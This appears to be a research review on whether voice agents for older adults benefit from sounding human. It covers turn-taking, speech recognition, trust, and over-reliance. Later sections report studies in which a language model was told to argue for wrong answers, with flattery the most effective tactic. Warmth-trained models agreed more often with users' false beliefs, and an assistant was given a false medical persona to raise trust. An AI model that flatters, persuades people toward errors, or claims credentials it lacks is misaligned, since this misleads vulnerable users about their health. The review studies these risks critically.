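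Some participants used the Echo as a tool but wanted more from it. The participant quoted in the title wanted to keep talking after the Echo greeted them personally, but it didn't keep track of what they had just said. Another had hoped for "more of a person feeling involved" and was a little disappointed that the Echo was "definitely AI". If the researchers had looked only at which features people used, they might have concluded that older users don't care about conversation, when the device couldn't offer much of it. Amazon and Google have since added language models to their speakers, which can now hold a conversation much better.

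Eleven of the 13 participants also enjoyed small social touches. One liked to say hello to the device and hear it say good morning, which she called "signs of life". Eight liked it when the device used their name, remembered a routine or suggested something useful. These wishes are mostly for sociability, and a plainly artificial agent could satisfy them. The participant who missed the feeling of a person wanted something more humanlike.

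Older users' preferences may also change over time. Mathur and colleagues cite an earlier study in which older adults could tell an assistant's personalities apart, but preferred different ones in short laboratory sessions than in longer use at home. Chin and colleagues cite a 16-week trial in which older people began by using the device for alarms and the weather and came to treat it more as a companion. Tang and colleagues' participants were still discovering features near the end of their eight weeks, and one said people her age might need longer.

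National figures on AI use don't show whether older people want humanlike voice agents. AARP found that use among Americans aged 50 and over had risen from 9% in 2023, according to The News International's *Why more retirees are turning to AI chatbots than ever* (2026). The article attributes the growth to everyday matters, such as enrolling in Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. People who use a chatbot for this get whatever voice and manner the company has chosen, so their use isn't evidence that they prefer them.

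### Differences between tasks, people and cultures

Fifteen of the people who commented on Berridge and colleagues' survey welcomed robots for physical tasks but not for social interaction. The researchers also cite earlier work in which older people wanted company from a robot only as a secondary function. People with these preferences could find a chatty manner annoying even if it is done well.

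The urgency of the task also matters. In Mathur and colleagues' storyboards, Robin explained itself by citing either something Arthur had said before or what his home's sensors were detecting. Participants found the sensor information especially helpful in emergencies, and it made more difference when Robin was less extraverted. A lunch reminder based on Arthur's habits may seem considerate, but if an agent says the stove is on, he needs to know how it can tell.

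In Singapore, people who rated their own health lower were more willing to use Ami, mainly those who had trouble concentrating or were less satisfied with life. Yow suggests they may have more reason to try a technology that offers conversation or support. A company that tests its product only on cheerful, healthy volunteers could therefore misjudge the people most likely to use it. These people may also have the fewest alternatives. If so, their willingness to use an agent is weak evidence that they would choose a machine over a visitor.

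In Berridge and colleagues' survey, the odds of a more hopeful answer about loneliness fell by about 2% with each extra year of age, which would come to about a third over 20 years. But when the researchers divided respondents by education, the link with age was significant only among those with a master's degree. Among people without a college degree, those who reported memory problems were more hopeful than the rest. Women were less comfortable than men with being allowed to think a companion was human, which matters because most people over 85 are women.

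Men and women also differed in the Turkish study. Twenty men wanted the option of a young female voice, which they described as softer and more understanding. Most women had no preference, but ten favoured the young male voice, one of them because she was tired of hearing a female voice all day. A company that gave everyone the most popular voice would follow the men's preferences more than the women's.

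Culture may partly explain people's interest in artificial companions, though researchers have rarely tested the same agent with older people in several countries. Dolan (2026), in *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion*, reports on a survey of more than 35,000 people in 35 countries. Cultural background and psychological needs strongly predicted whether people would trust AI as a doctor, teacher or companion. The survey covered people in general, so it can't show whether the same differences hold among older people.

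Rızvanoğlu and Yücel's participants gave reasons that partly reflected how their generation had grown up. They did not want to burden their families with complaints or let outsiders know about private troubles. One woman felt that people like her had to "resolve everything inside the house", and a talking speaker offered her a way to confide without telling another person. But many of the Americans who commented on Berridge and colleagues' survey saw the listening device itself as the threat to their privacy.

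## Is natural conversation easier for older users?

Designers such as Skuler argue that an older person can use a talking agent without learning anything new, because she already knows how to hold a conversation. This is true only if the agent can accept her own wording, let her finish, handle interruptions, recognize her speech correctly and speak in a way she can follow. A lifelike voice doesn't guarantee any of these abilities, and an agent may do some of them well and others badly.

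### From commands to conversation

Speaking is easier than typing for older people in some ways. *Understanding Barriers and Design Opportunities to Improve Healthcare and QOL* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier comparisons of the two. In one, older adults dictated text as fast as younger adults but were much slower with a keyboard or by hand. In another, older adults preferred speaking to typing on a touchscreen.

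Early smart speakers let older users speak their requests but did not accept ordinary conversation. Kim (2021), in *Exploring How Older Adults Use a Smart Speaker–Based Voice Assistant*, introduced an Amazon Echo to 18 residents of an American assisted-living facility, aged 74 to 91, who had never used one. They tried it in groups of three, with cards that suggested commands such as "Alexa, will it rain this weekend?" At first they liked it because they only had to speak, and they often thanked it. But they struggled to phrase their own requests in a way the Echo would accept. Some also misunderstood how it worked, and one asked what it cost a month.

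Language models have removed most of the need for fixed commands, and this has made ease of use harder to measure. In *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, Zubatiy, Mathur and colleagues (2027) look back on more than eight years of their research. In three ten-week rounds, they put Google's older assistant in the homes of 26 pairs of people, one with mild cognitive impairment and the other their carer. They logged 9,328 interactions and at first took frequent use as a sign of success. But every failed attempt also counted as an interaction, and some of the heavier users were unhappy.

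Seven of the pairs also received medication reminders over 20 weeks. About 38% of the interactions in that study came from misunderstandings. For example, a user might ask, "Are you sure I have not taken it?", and the assistant could not explain why it had given the reminder. The user then rephrased the question or described her pill organiser, so the misunderstanding looked like a lively conversation in the log.

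The team is now installing Echo Dots with a language-model voice agent called Robin in the apartments of older people in an assisted living community. Conversations can last over five minutes, with dozens of turns. Robin also checks in twice a day at times the resident chooses. One resident asked, "Do I have to do anything or will it just work?" A resident who hears a reminder and takes her pill without replying has had the help she needed, but a count of her replies would not show it.

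Zubatiy and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to what users report than to how much they talk. The Robin study is too recent to show whether residents find the new system easier. It does suggest that fluent talk raises expectations, since a retired English teacher said Robin discussed her book like "a student who used SparkNotes", a brand of study guides.

### How an agent decides that someone has finished

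The most common gap between turns in conversation is under 0.2 seconds, according to research on ten languages cited in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026). Listeners reply this quickly by planning what to say while the other person is still talking.

Many voice agents treat a user's turn as over once a program called a voice activity detector has found no speech for a set time. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes this as the common way to detect the end of a turn and links it to complaints that ChatGPT's voice mode interrupted people during short pauses. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, also gives this method as the default, and its example sets the wait at 0.5 seconds.

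Suppose an agent asks Margaret, from the earlier example, about her tablets. She replies, "I took the white one", pauses for 1.2 seconds, and adds, "but not the blue one." Later she answers another question with just "Yes." The table compares three rules, assuming the agent needs another 0.6 seconds to prepare each reply. The figures are illustrative.

| Rule | What happens at her pause | Silence after "Yes" |
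|---|---|---|
| Wait 0.7 seconds | The agent ends her turn before she mentions the blue tablet | 1.3 seconds |
| Wait 1.5 seconds | She finishes | 2.1 seconds |
| Wait 0.7 seconds if her words seem complete, otherwise 1.5 | The agent ends her turn, because "I took the white one" is a complete sentence | 1.3 seconds |

The longer wait keeps the agent from interrupting her but adds 0.8 seconds to every reply, or 32 seconds over 40 replies. She may also take the silence to mean the agent hasn't heard her, and start again just as it begins to speak. The third rule would have worked if she had paused after "I took the white one, but".

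Measurements of real speech show the same conflict. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (Bayrak, Korkmaz et al., 2026) analysed nearly two hours of video calls between six Turkish speakers. The median pause within a turn was 0.50 seconds. An agent using silence alone would have to wait 1.38 seconds before every reply to avoid interrupting more than a tenth of these pauses. Adding a language model that judged whether the words sounded finished shortened this wait by only about 0.1 seconds, partly because people often pause after a complete clause and then continue.

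Bayrak and colleagues did not choose their speakers by age, and the conflict is probably worse for older people. *Evaluating Older Users' Experiences with Commercial Dialogue Systems* (2019) notes that older people tend to pause more often and for longer, which can make a system time out or repeat its question. *Pause characteristics of sentence production in Parkinson’s disease* suggests declining working memory and slower processing as likely reasons. Dementia disrupts timing further. *Developing Conversational Speech Systems for Robots to Detect Speech Biomarkers of Cognition* (2025) explains that people with dementia may struggle to predict when the other speaker will finish or to prepare an answer in time, so they leave longer gaps and also talk over the other speaker more.

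Better detectors vary how long the agent waits before replying. OpenAI offers one that waits longer when the user's speech trails off, as with "uhhm", and developers can set its "eagerness" to low so that users can take their time. The robot in *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) uses the user's words and the sound of both voices to judge when to reply. In ideal conditions it lets someone pause for up to three seconds, but replies after half a second when the turn is clearly over. That would suit Margaret well, but she can't change a setting meant for developers, so she depends on the company to choose one that gives her enough time or to let her choose it herself.

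### Interruptions and listening signals

Human listeners say "mm-hm" to show that they are following, which linguists call a backchannel, and they sometimes interrupt. *Toward Enabling Natural Conversation with Older Adults*, presented in 2025 at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction, describes a voice agent that supports both. The researchers first studied how older adults commonly use interruptions in natural conversation. They then built the agent on a language model and had each participant compare it with a version that lacked both features. Participants felt that conversations with the first agent were more natural, engaging and fluent.

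This is the most direct support for the designers' claim, but it came from an exploratory study that added both abilities at once, so either one might explain the result. A conversation can also feel fluent without helping anyone understand a leaflet or correct a mistake. Older people elsewhere may react differently too, since whether an interruption seems rude or cooperative depends partly on culture, according to research cited in *RESPOND* (2026).

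The wording of a listening signal also matters. *TalkTive* (Ding, Kang and colleagues, 2022) tested an agent that gave such signals during screening for cognitive disorders. Its 36 older participants appreciated "please keep going" more than "hmm". People rarely say "please keep going" to a friend, but it is an explicit request to continue, and someone with poor hearing is less likely to miss it.

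Agents also have to cope with backchannels, the short sounds such as "mm-hm" that users make while listening. Popoca Moran and colleagues tested three agents that negotiated freight prices in Spanish, playing each the same recordings of one speaker. Two were cascades of separate programs, and with their default settings they stopped talking at almost every backchannel. When the recorded speaker said "ok" over the agent, one cascade registered a deal in 3 of 15 calls and the other in 2 of 15. GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that listens while it speaks, never did so. These counts are small, and no older person took part, but a similar mistake at home could matter. If an older user murmurs "ok" while an agent reads out her evening tablets, it might record that she has taken them.

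An agent that stops for a real interruption must then handle it correctly. In an example from *IHBench* (2026), a caller breaks into an explanation of an insurance claim to say that an address was for work, not home. The agent has to recognise the correction, use it, and resume at the right step without repeating what the caller has already heard. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) tested whether language models for clinical voice agents still asked the necessary questions and gave the necessary advice after an interruption. Every model failed in at least one type of case. Adding a brief apology helped some models but not others, so the paper recommends that agents keep a record of unanswered questions and undelivered advice. Such a record would help Margaret more than a convincing apology.

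### Would older users rather wait?

Waiting for the end of a turn is only part of the delay. Popoca Moran and colleagues measured the time from the end of the caller's speech to the first sound of a proper answer. The median was 2.4 seconds for GPT-Live, and 2.6 and 3.1 for the two cascades. Answers took about a second longer when the agent had to use another program, for instance to check a price. The cascades' own software understated the wait by 9% and 22%, mostly because it did not count the time the sound took to travel. A company may therefore quote a delay of under a second when its customers always wait longer.

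An experiment in Taiwan has encouraged the idea that older people prefer slow replies. In *The effects of response time on older and young adults’ interaction experience*, Wang and Lo (2025) studied 77 people aged 18 to 23 and 83 aged 56 to 81. Participants exchanged typed messages with a chatbot for five days, usually for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The chatbot replied either instantly or after a random delay of 10 to 60 seconds. The paper gives the instant reply time as about 3 seconds in one place and 0.1 seconds in another.

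| Average rating out of 7 | Older, instant | Older, delayed | Younger, instant | Younger, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.89 | 4.20 | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| Intention to use | 4.73 | 4.64 | 4.33 | 3.43 |
| Sense of social presence | 4.46 | 4.65 | 4.06 | 3.83 |

Wang and Lo conclude that older adults preferred the delay, but it is safer to conclude that the delay bothered them less than it bothered younger people. The effect of delay on satisfaction differed significantly between the age groups, mainly because younger people disliked waiting. The older group's satisfaction rose by 0.31, about one standard error, so chance could easily explain the increase. Their intention to use the chatbot fell slightly.

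The chatbot was also unusual in having four characters that all answered every message. Older participants may have welcomed a delay because it spared them from getting four replies at once.

Even if older users clearly preferred delayed replies to typed messages, we could conclude little about speech. Someone who types a message can do something else while waiting, but half a minute of silence on the telephone suggests that the line has gone dead. Vinay et al. (2025) gave older adults a spoken agent called GRACE that led cognitive exercises, and found that its response delays, among other things, needed improvement. The Taiwanese result gives designers some reason to risk a slightly longer wait with older users, but no reason to delay the agent's reply once the user has clearly finished.

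### How well agents hear older voices

An agent that waits long enough for a user to speak may still misrecognise the words. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Alexa, such as "Alexa, turn off the bedroom light." Whisper made about 12 errors per 100 words for people with normal cognition, 14 for those with mild cognitive impairment and 32 for those with dementia. The first two figures did not differ significantly, and age had no significant effect after accounting for cognitive status.

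People with dementia spoke more slowly and quietly, and their loudness varied more from moment to moment. Both quietness and varying loudness predicted more speech recognition errors. The larger version of Whisper reduced errors for everyone, most of all for people with dementia. The real gap in errors between people with dementia and other participants may well be wider than the study found, because participants read from a script and the researchers left out people with severe impairment. They also excluded two people with dementia from the error analysis because they had trouble saying "Alexa" to wake the device.

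Speech recognition error rates for older people vary widely between studies. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) reports 8.6% for a larger Whisper model on older people's spontaneous speech. In *Decoding while Adapting* (2026), adjusting Whisper to each speaker in a collection of recordings from dementia research cut the rate by 0.61 percentage points, a relative reduction of 2.99%. These figures imply that the rate fell from about 20.4% to 19.8%, which still leaves about one word in five wrong.

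Speech recognition can be less accurate for very old speakers even if it isn't for 70-year-olds. In *WildElder* (2025), a study of Chinese speech, errors stayed fairly stable between 70 and 85 and rose markedly after 85. The recogniser also got about 17% of characters wrong for men and 10% for women. Age differences also depend on the recogniser. On one set of recordings in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group with Whisper models and the lowest with Qwen3 models. A company therefore can't assume that a recogniser tested on younger customers will work equally well for older ones.

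Whisper tends to drop hesitations from older people's speech, according to *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* This rarely changes the meaning, though a turn detector that uses only the transcript would miss an "um" that showed the speaker had more to say. Errors in numbers are more serious. In the freight negotiations, the two cascades made only 5 or 6 errors per 100 words but got about 13% of spoken amounts wrong, compared with about 3% for GPT-Live. A system with the cascades' error rates might follow Margaret's story about her garden well and still write down the wrong dose.

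Language models can repair some of this damage by working out what a garbled sentence probably meant, or by asking the user. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), a month-long study in people's homes, found that an assistant with a language model still stopped listening too early and misheard words, but could ask users to repeat or clarify when it couldn't work out what they wanted. Asking is safer than guessing when the missing word is a dose, because a fluent reply based on a wrong guess gives the user no sign that anything went wrong.

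Cohn and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with recognition errors that don't require the agent to sound more human. The first is to adapt the recogniser to its owner, who would read out a few phrases during setup and again from time to time. The second is to let users or authorised carers listen to doubtful recordings and correct the transcripts later, since people with dementia may not notice an error during the conversation. The user would decide whether a carer could hear the recordings.

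### How well older listeners follow the agent

There is much less evidence about the agent's own voice. The older adults who tried GRACE found it easy to understand, but Vinay et al. list voice quality and delays as things to improve. "Easy to understand" may also refer to what GRACE said rather than how clearly it spoke. A better test would be to play older listeners sentences such as "Take two of the small tablets at six", both in a quiet room and with a television on, and ask them to repeat what they heard. Researchers could then vary the speed and realism of the voice separately.

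Preferences are a poor substitute for such tests. Most participants in the Turkish speaker experiment preferred a young voice to an older, slower one, but they might have caught more words from the slow voice. The two hearing-aid users in Kim's study had no trouble in conversation, but Kim notes that people with hearing aids often struggle with background noise or with speech that lacks context. An agent that suddenly says "It's at three" may confuse someone who would have understood "Your doctor's appointment is at three." The second sentence is longer and less like casual conversation, but it gives the listener more chances to catch the meaning.

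### Which humanlike features make conversation easier

The features that help most are those that make the agent listen well. If it accepts ordinary wording, users don't have to memorise commands, and if it waits through pauses, they have time to find the word they want. If it also stops when interrupted, takes in the correction and returns to the right place, they can fix a mistake without starting again. Asking "Did you say fifteen or fifty?" also makes mistakes easier to fix. The plainly artificial agent described earlier could have all of these features.

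Giving the agent a first name or a sense of humour, or having it say it was worried, does not help it hear or help the user speak. These features add personality, which some people enjoy, but they can get in the way. Georgia Tech reports that older users want a straightforward answer in urgent situations and more conversation in casual ones. Intonation is harder to classify because stressing "two" in "take two tablets" could help a listener catch the number, whereas a sympathetic sigh only makes the agent seem to care.

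Some useful features aren't humanlike. An agent can repeat an appointment ten times without getting impatient, or show it in large print. Cohn and colleagues describe a system for people with cognitive impairment in which the user presses a button to start and stop recording, so the agent doesn't have to detect when she has finished speaking. However, Chen and colleagues cite a study of food diaries in which reporting by voice alone was faster and produced fewer errors than combining voice with a button. Even so, someone who speaks slowly but has steady hands may find a button easier than trying to finish before a timer runs out.

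## Does a humanlike voice make older users trust too much?

Critics fear that an older user who enjoys talking to a humanlike agent will also believe whatever it tells her. Some trust is warranted, because much of what current agents say is correct, and a user who ignores good advice about her medication could come to harm. Trust is excessive when it leads her to accept answers she should have doubted.

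### Trust and over-reliance

Trust is a user's belief that the agent is accurate, honest or well-meaning, and researchers usually measure it by asking for ratings. Over-reliance is acting on the agent's output, or leaving it unchecked, when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also defines the opposite failing, under-reliance, as rejecting correct advice. Users can rely on an agent more or less than they trust it. For example, a user may rate an agent highly and still ring the pharmacist to check what it said. Another may distrust the agent but follow its advice because ringing is a nuisance.

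*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) distinguishes four possible outcomes when someone receives advice from an AI system.

| | The user follows the advice | The user overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding |
| The advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective overriding |

To measure over-reliance (the bottom left cell), an experiment must include both right and wrong answers and record whether participants act on the wrong ones or check them. In an invented example, people follow 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones from a humanlike voice, but 60% and 20% from a flat voice. The humanlike voice causes more over-reliance and less under-reliance. If nine answers in ten are right, users of the humanlike voice make the correct decision 78% of the time and users of the flat voice 62%. The flat voice could still be safer if the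 wrong answers are about medication doses and the right ones are about the weather.

*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* describes one way to record both how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Participants chose which of two countries had the larger population, and the AI then always recommended the other one. The drawback is that only people who had first chosen correctly received wrong advice.

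### Hearing the answers as well as reading them

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) compared how 1,485 American adults reacted to a simulated language model. The oldest of the four groups had 380 people aged 58 to 77. Everyone had used voice technology before, and nobody reported a hearing disorder.

Participants clicked to submit 20 ready-made questions about cooking, travel, careers, health and medication. One question was about taking Topamax, a prescription medicine, with the painkiller Tylenol. About half the participants only read the answers, while the rest also heard a female synthetic voice read them aloud. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Participants rated the accuracy and risk of each answer and said whether they would check it with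 another source. At the end they rated the system as a whole.

| Measure | Effect of adding speech | Differences by age |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | Higher | Oldest group above average |
| Accuracy of answers | Higher | Oldest group below average |
| Overall trustworthiness | None reported | Oldest group close to average |
| Emotional trust | None reported | Slightly higher with age |
| Risk of answers | None | None |
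| Intention to check | None | Depended on the subject |

Speech made the system seem more humanlike and more accurate, and these effects were similar at every age. Whether the system called itself "I" or "the system" did not change how humanlike it seemed, perhaps because participants stopped noticing a phrase that opened all 20 answers.

The effect on perceived accuracy was small. Cohn and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.12. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. Here, the event is a participant giving a higher accuracy rating instead of a lower one.

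The figure of 1.12 doesn't compare speech directly with text. The analysis used sum coding, which measures each condition from the midpoint between the two. If speech counted as +1 and text as −1, as is usual with this method, then going from text to speech takes two steps. Each step multiplies the odds by 1.12, so the full contrast is:

1.12 × 1.12 ≈ 1.25

If someone who only reads the answers would rate half of them "mostly accurate" or better, adding speech would raise the odds of that rating from 1 to 1.25, or a 56% chance. For someone who would already give that rating 80% of the time, the chance would rise to 83%. On the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.04 to 1.49, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice as large as estimated. Speech also added only about half a point to a human-likeness score with a maximum of 25.

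Every answer in the experiment was accurate, so participants who rated the spoken answers as more accurate were closer to the truth. The oldest group's lower ratings were further from it, even though they may look like sensible caution. This group also found the system more humanlike than the average participant did, so people who see an agent as humanlike don't always believe what it says.

The evidence on emotional trust is weaker. Participants were asked whether the system was honest, unbiased, knowledgeable and acting in their best interest, and each yes added one point to their score. The score rose by 0.06 points for each standard deviation of age, so people three standard deviations apart in age would differ by less than a fifth of a point. The four answers were also weakly correlated (Cronbach's alpha 0.47, where researchers usually look for at least 0.7), so it is unclear what the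 total measures.

Older participants were more inclined than younger ones to check answers about health and medication, but less inclined to check those about cooking, travel and careers. Each additional standard deviation of age was associated with 40% higher odds of a firmer intention to check an answer about medication, and 24% lower odds for cooking. Cohn and colleagues suggest that people over 60 see bad medical information as more dangerous because they are more likely to have a health condition and take several medicines. This is reassuring, but people who say they would check may not do so when it can mean waiting half an hour on hold to a surgery.

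Speech had no significant effect on people's intention to check answers in an analysis that held their accuracy ratings constant. However, speech made answers seem more accurate, and people were less inclined to check answers they thought accurate. Speech may therefore have reduced checking indirectly, which this analysis would not have captured. Any such reduction was probably tiny, because speech had such a small effect on perceived accuracy.

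A larger problem is that the experiment compared spoken answers with text alone, not a humanlike voice with a robotic one. A buzzing voice of the kind Schneier and Raghavan propose might have raised perceived accuracy just as much. Participants who heard the answers could also read them, but smart speaker owners may have no text to look back at.

### An apparent age and a false profession

Goodman (2024) compared different voices in a doctoral dissertation at North Carolina State University, *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*. The participants were 77 people aged 18 to 29 and 73 aged 65 to 78, about half of whom used a hearing aid or similar device. They read descriptions of a patient's symptoms with three possible diagnoses, one needing immediate care, one an appointment and one only care at home. A synthetic voice then named one diagnosis and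 recommended what to do. Participants rated how likely they would be to follow the recommendation themselves.

| Average rating | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the voices (out of 5) | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| Likelihood of following all advice (out of 7) | 5.40 | 6.07 |
| Advice to seek immediate care | 5.41 | 6.37 |
| Advice to make an appointment | 5.35 | 6.19 |
| Advice to care for oneself at home | 5.20 | 5.59 |

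The two groups did not differ significantly in trust, but the older group was much more willing to follow the advice. Trust and willingness were correlated at 0.48, so trust accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in willingness. Measuring trust alone would have missed the main difference between the age groups.

Older participants were more cautious when the voice told them to stay at home, which is the advice most likely to leave an emergency untreated if it is wrong. Their average was still above the younger group's. But Goodman did not vary whether the advice was right, and nobody had to act on it. The groups also differed in more than age, since the older participants were paid volunteers from a recruitment company and the younger ones were students earning course credit.

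Each participant heard four voices, meant to sound like a younger man, a younger woman, an older man and an older woman. The choice of voice explained about 2% of the variation in trust. The younger man's voice scored highest, at 3.29, and the others scored between 3.18 and 3.24. Older participants trusted all four about equally. The younger man's voice also drew seven comments that it seemed human, while no other voice drew more than one. This hints that sounding human increases trust, but seven comments are weak evidence.

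Goodman made the older voices slower and lower-pitched, with a slight shake, but participants guessed on average that the male voice was 43 and the female voice 39. The experiment therefore can't show how people respond to a voice that sounds 75.

Giving an assistant a false profession had a clearer effect in a study in Panzhihua, a city in south-west China. Researchers had 106 people aged 61 to 84 ask a voice assistant scripted questions about diet, exercise and colds, while an experimenter secretly played recorded answers. Each participant used two assistants, which both had a young woman's voice and gave the same information. A card introduced one as Xiao Li, who had an ordinary job, and the other as Doctor Li, who had a medical background.

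Participants trusted Doctor Li's ability and integrity more. One explained that "she graduated from a medical university and has experience". The title raised trust without improving the answers. This is good evidence that a designer can win unearned trust from older people, though through a persona rather than a humanlike voice. The researchers recommend giving agents a medical background to increase trust and acceptance. But an agent that has never qualified in medicine should not be given one, just as an unqualified person should not wear a doctor's badge.

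Half the participants heard assistants that made small talk and offered encouragement, and the other half heard plainer ones. Participants trusted the sociable assistants' ability and integrity more, which fits older users' general preference for agreeable agents. People who seldom used digital devices trusted the plain assistants' integrity less than daily users did, but experience made no significant difference with the sociable ones. A sociable manner may therefore raise trust most among people who have little experience of such systems, and who may be less likely to notice when one is wrong. Participants followed the assistant's instructions for a chest exercise, but this was a set task, so it doesn't show whether they would have chosen to act on its advice.

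### Do people act on wrong advice?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave some participants wrong advice and recorded what they decided. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model by typed chat and answered those five again. The researchers told the model to always argue for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

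When participants learned the correct answer after each chat, they went along with the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they could not tell the two apart. The model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the model that was always right 38%.

At home, people often get no feedback either. If an agent tells Margaret that she can safely take her blood pressure tablet late, and she feels fine afterwards, she doesn't know whether the advice was correct. She might use the agent for a year and be no better at judging its advice.

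Some of the findings suggest why a conversational agent could be persuasive. Discussing a question with the model changed more minds than being told which answer was correct, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. But participants also followed a language model more often than they followed another human participant (83% against 65%), so making a machine seem more human won't necessarily make people defer to it more.

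The experiment used typed chat, and the participants in its first part were students with a mean age of 21.6. The model's arguments for wrong answers were also meant to mislead people. An agent that mishears a dose makes a different kind of mistake, which might be easier or harder to spot.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how older people respond when an AI system disagrees with them. The participants were 74 Japanese adults aged 65 to 83 and 56 students aged 19 to 28. They judged whether it was acceptable to kill one person to save five, in one case by switching a runaway trolley to another track and in the other by pushing a man off a footbridge. Half judged the footbridge case first. They all then read aloud an argument from ChatGPT against their own answer and judged each case again.

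| Share who reversed their judgment | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the track | 23% | 39% |
| Pushing the man | 32% | 41% |

The overall age difference in reversals could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but older people moved their ratings significantly further than younger people in the switch case. In the footbridge case, the older people who reversed their judgment scored lower on nearly all the cognitive tests. General trust in AI did not predict who changed their mind, which is another reason not to treat trust ratings as a measure of reliance.

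These changes of mind weren't over-reliance, because neither dilemma has a right answer, and someone who reconsiders after hearing a good argument may be reasoning well. Tamura and colleagues did not test whether the same argument would have worked as well coming from a person. Only 9 of the 74 older participants had used a language model before, so they may have been responding to the novelty of using one.

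Other evidence suggests that older people are harder to persuade. In the experiment in *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, the likelihood of relying on an AI system's advice fell by 0.36 percentage points with each year of age, which would come to about 11 points over 30 years. *Generative AI use before medical visits* found that, among Poles who had used AI for health questions, average trust in AI was 4.21 out of 5 at ages 25 to 34 and 1.76 at 65 and over. The survey recruited people through social media, so its older respondents were probably unusual, and they may still follow AI advice despite their low trust. Participants in *But it sounded confident* often doubted inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot, but in some scenarios a notable number agreed with it.

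None of these experiments had a spoken agent give older people wrong advice and recorded what they did. Nor did any compare a humanlike voice with a plainly artificial one that gave the same wrong answer, so it is unknown whether a humanlike voice makes older users rely too much on an agent. The evidence is even thinner for people with dementia. None of Tamura and colleagues' participants reported a history of it, and the Panzhihua researchers chose people who seemed cognitively healthy. The experiments were also too short to show whether people who become emotionally dependent on an agent are slower to doubt it.

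The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask older people to sort sweets into a pill organiser while an agent reads out instructions, some of which contradict a printed leaflet. Half would hear a natural voice and half would hear the same words in an electronic one. The researchers could then count how often people followed a wrong instruction, looked at the leaflet or asked the agent to repeat itself. They could also test simple protections, such as warnings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias.

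### Do warmer models make more mistakes?

A humanlike agent could also do harm by being wrong more often, even if users trusted it no more than any other agent. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had a language model rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts the same. They trained five language models on the rewritten conversations, then tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

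Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user said.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
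| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The combination in the last row is likely to come up often when lonely people talk to companion agents. If Margaret says she feels wretched and thinks she should take two tablets to make up for the one she missed, a warm model may be more likely to agree with her.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies, to test whether any retraining would increase errors as much. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, also increased errors in some cases, but less consistently.

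In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth causes the loss of accuracy. They trained three models on a larger set of conversations from the same source, either with ChatGPT's original replies or with warm versions of them. The models trained on the original replies lost accuracy on medical exam questions, which should not have happened if warmth were the cause.

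| Medical questions correct | Before retraining | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 58% | 59% |

Shi and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual questions. Their results show that retraining can reduce accuracy without added warmth. The results don't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models kept their accuracy so well, but cold replies are short and direct, so training on them may be better practice for factual questions.

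Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that warmth can reduce accuracy even without retraining. When they instructed models to be warm in every reply, Llama's medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 22%, and GPT-4o-mini's general knowledge score fell from 73% to 62%. Llama's mathematics score improved, so warmth doesn't always reduce accuracy, but a company that makes its agent warmer should retest its answers, including with users who sound upset.

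Both teams tested text, and neither tested how people responded to the mistakes. Their findings concern warm wording more than a warm voice. In a cascade, the synthesiser only reads out a finished reply, so a gentler voice can't make the answer less accurate. Warm wording might reduce accuracy, and could do so just as easily in an agent with an electronic voice and no name, so the third position, which keeps the warmth and removes the human disguise, does not avoid this problem.

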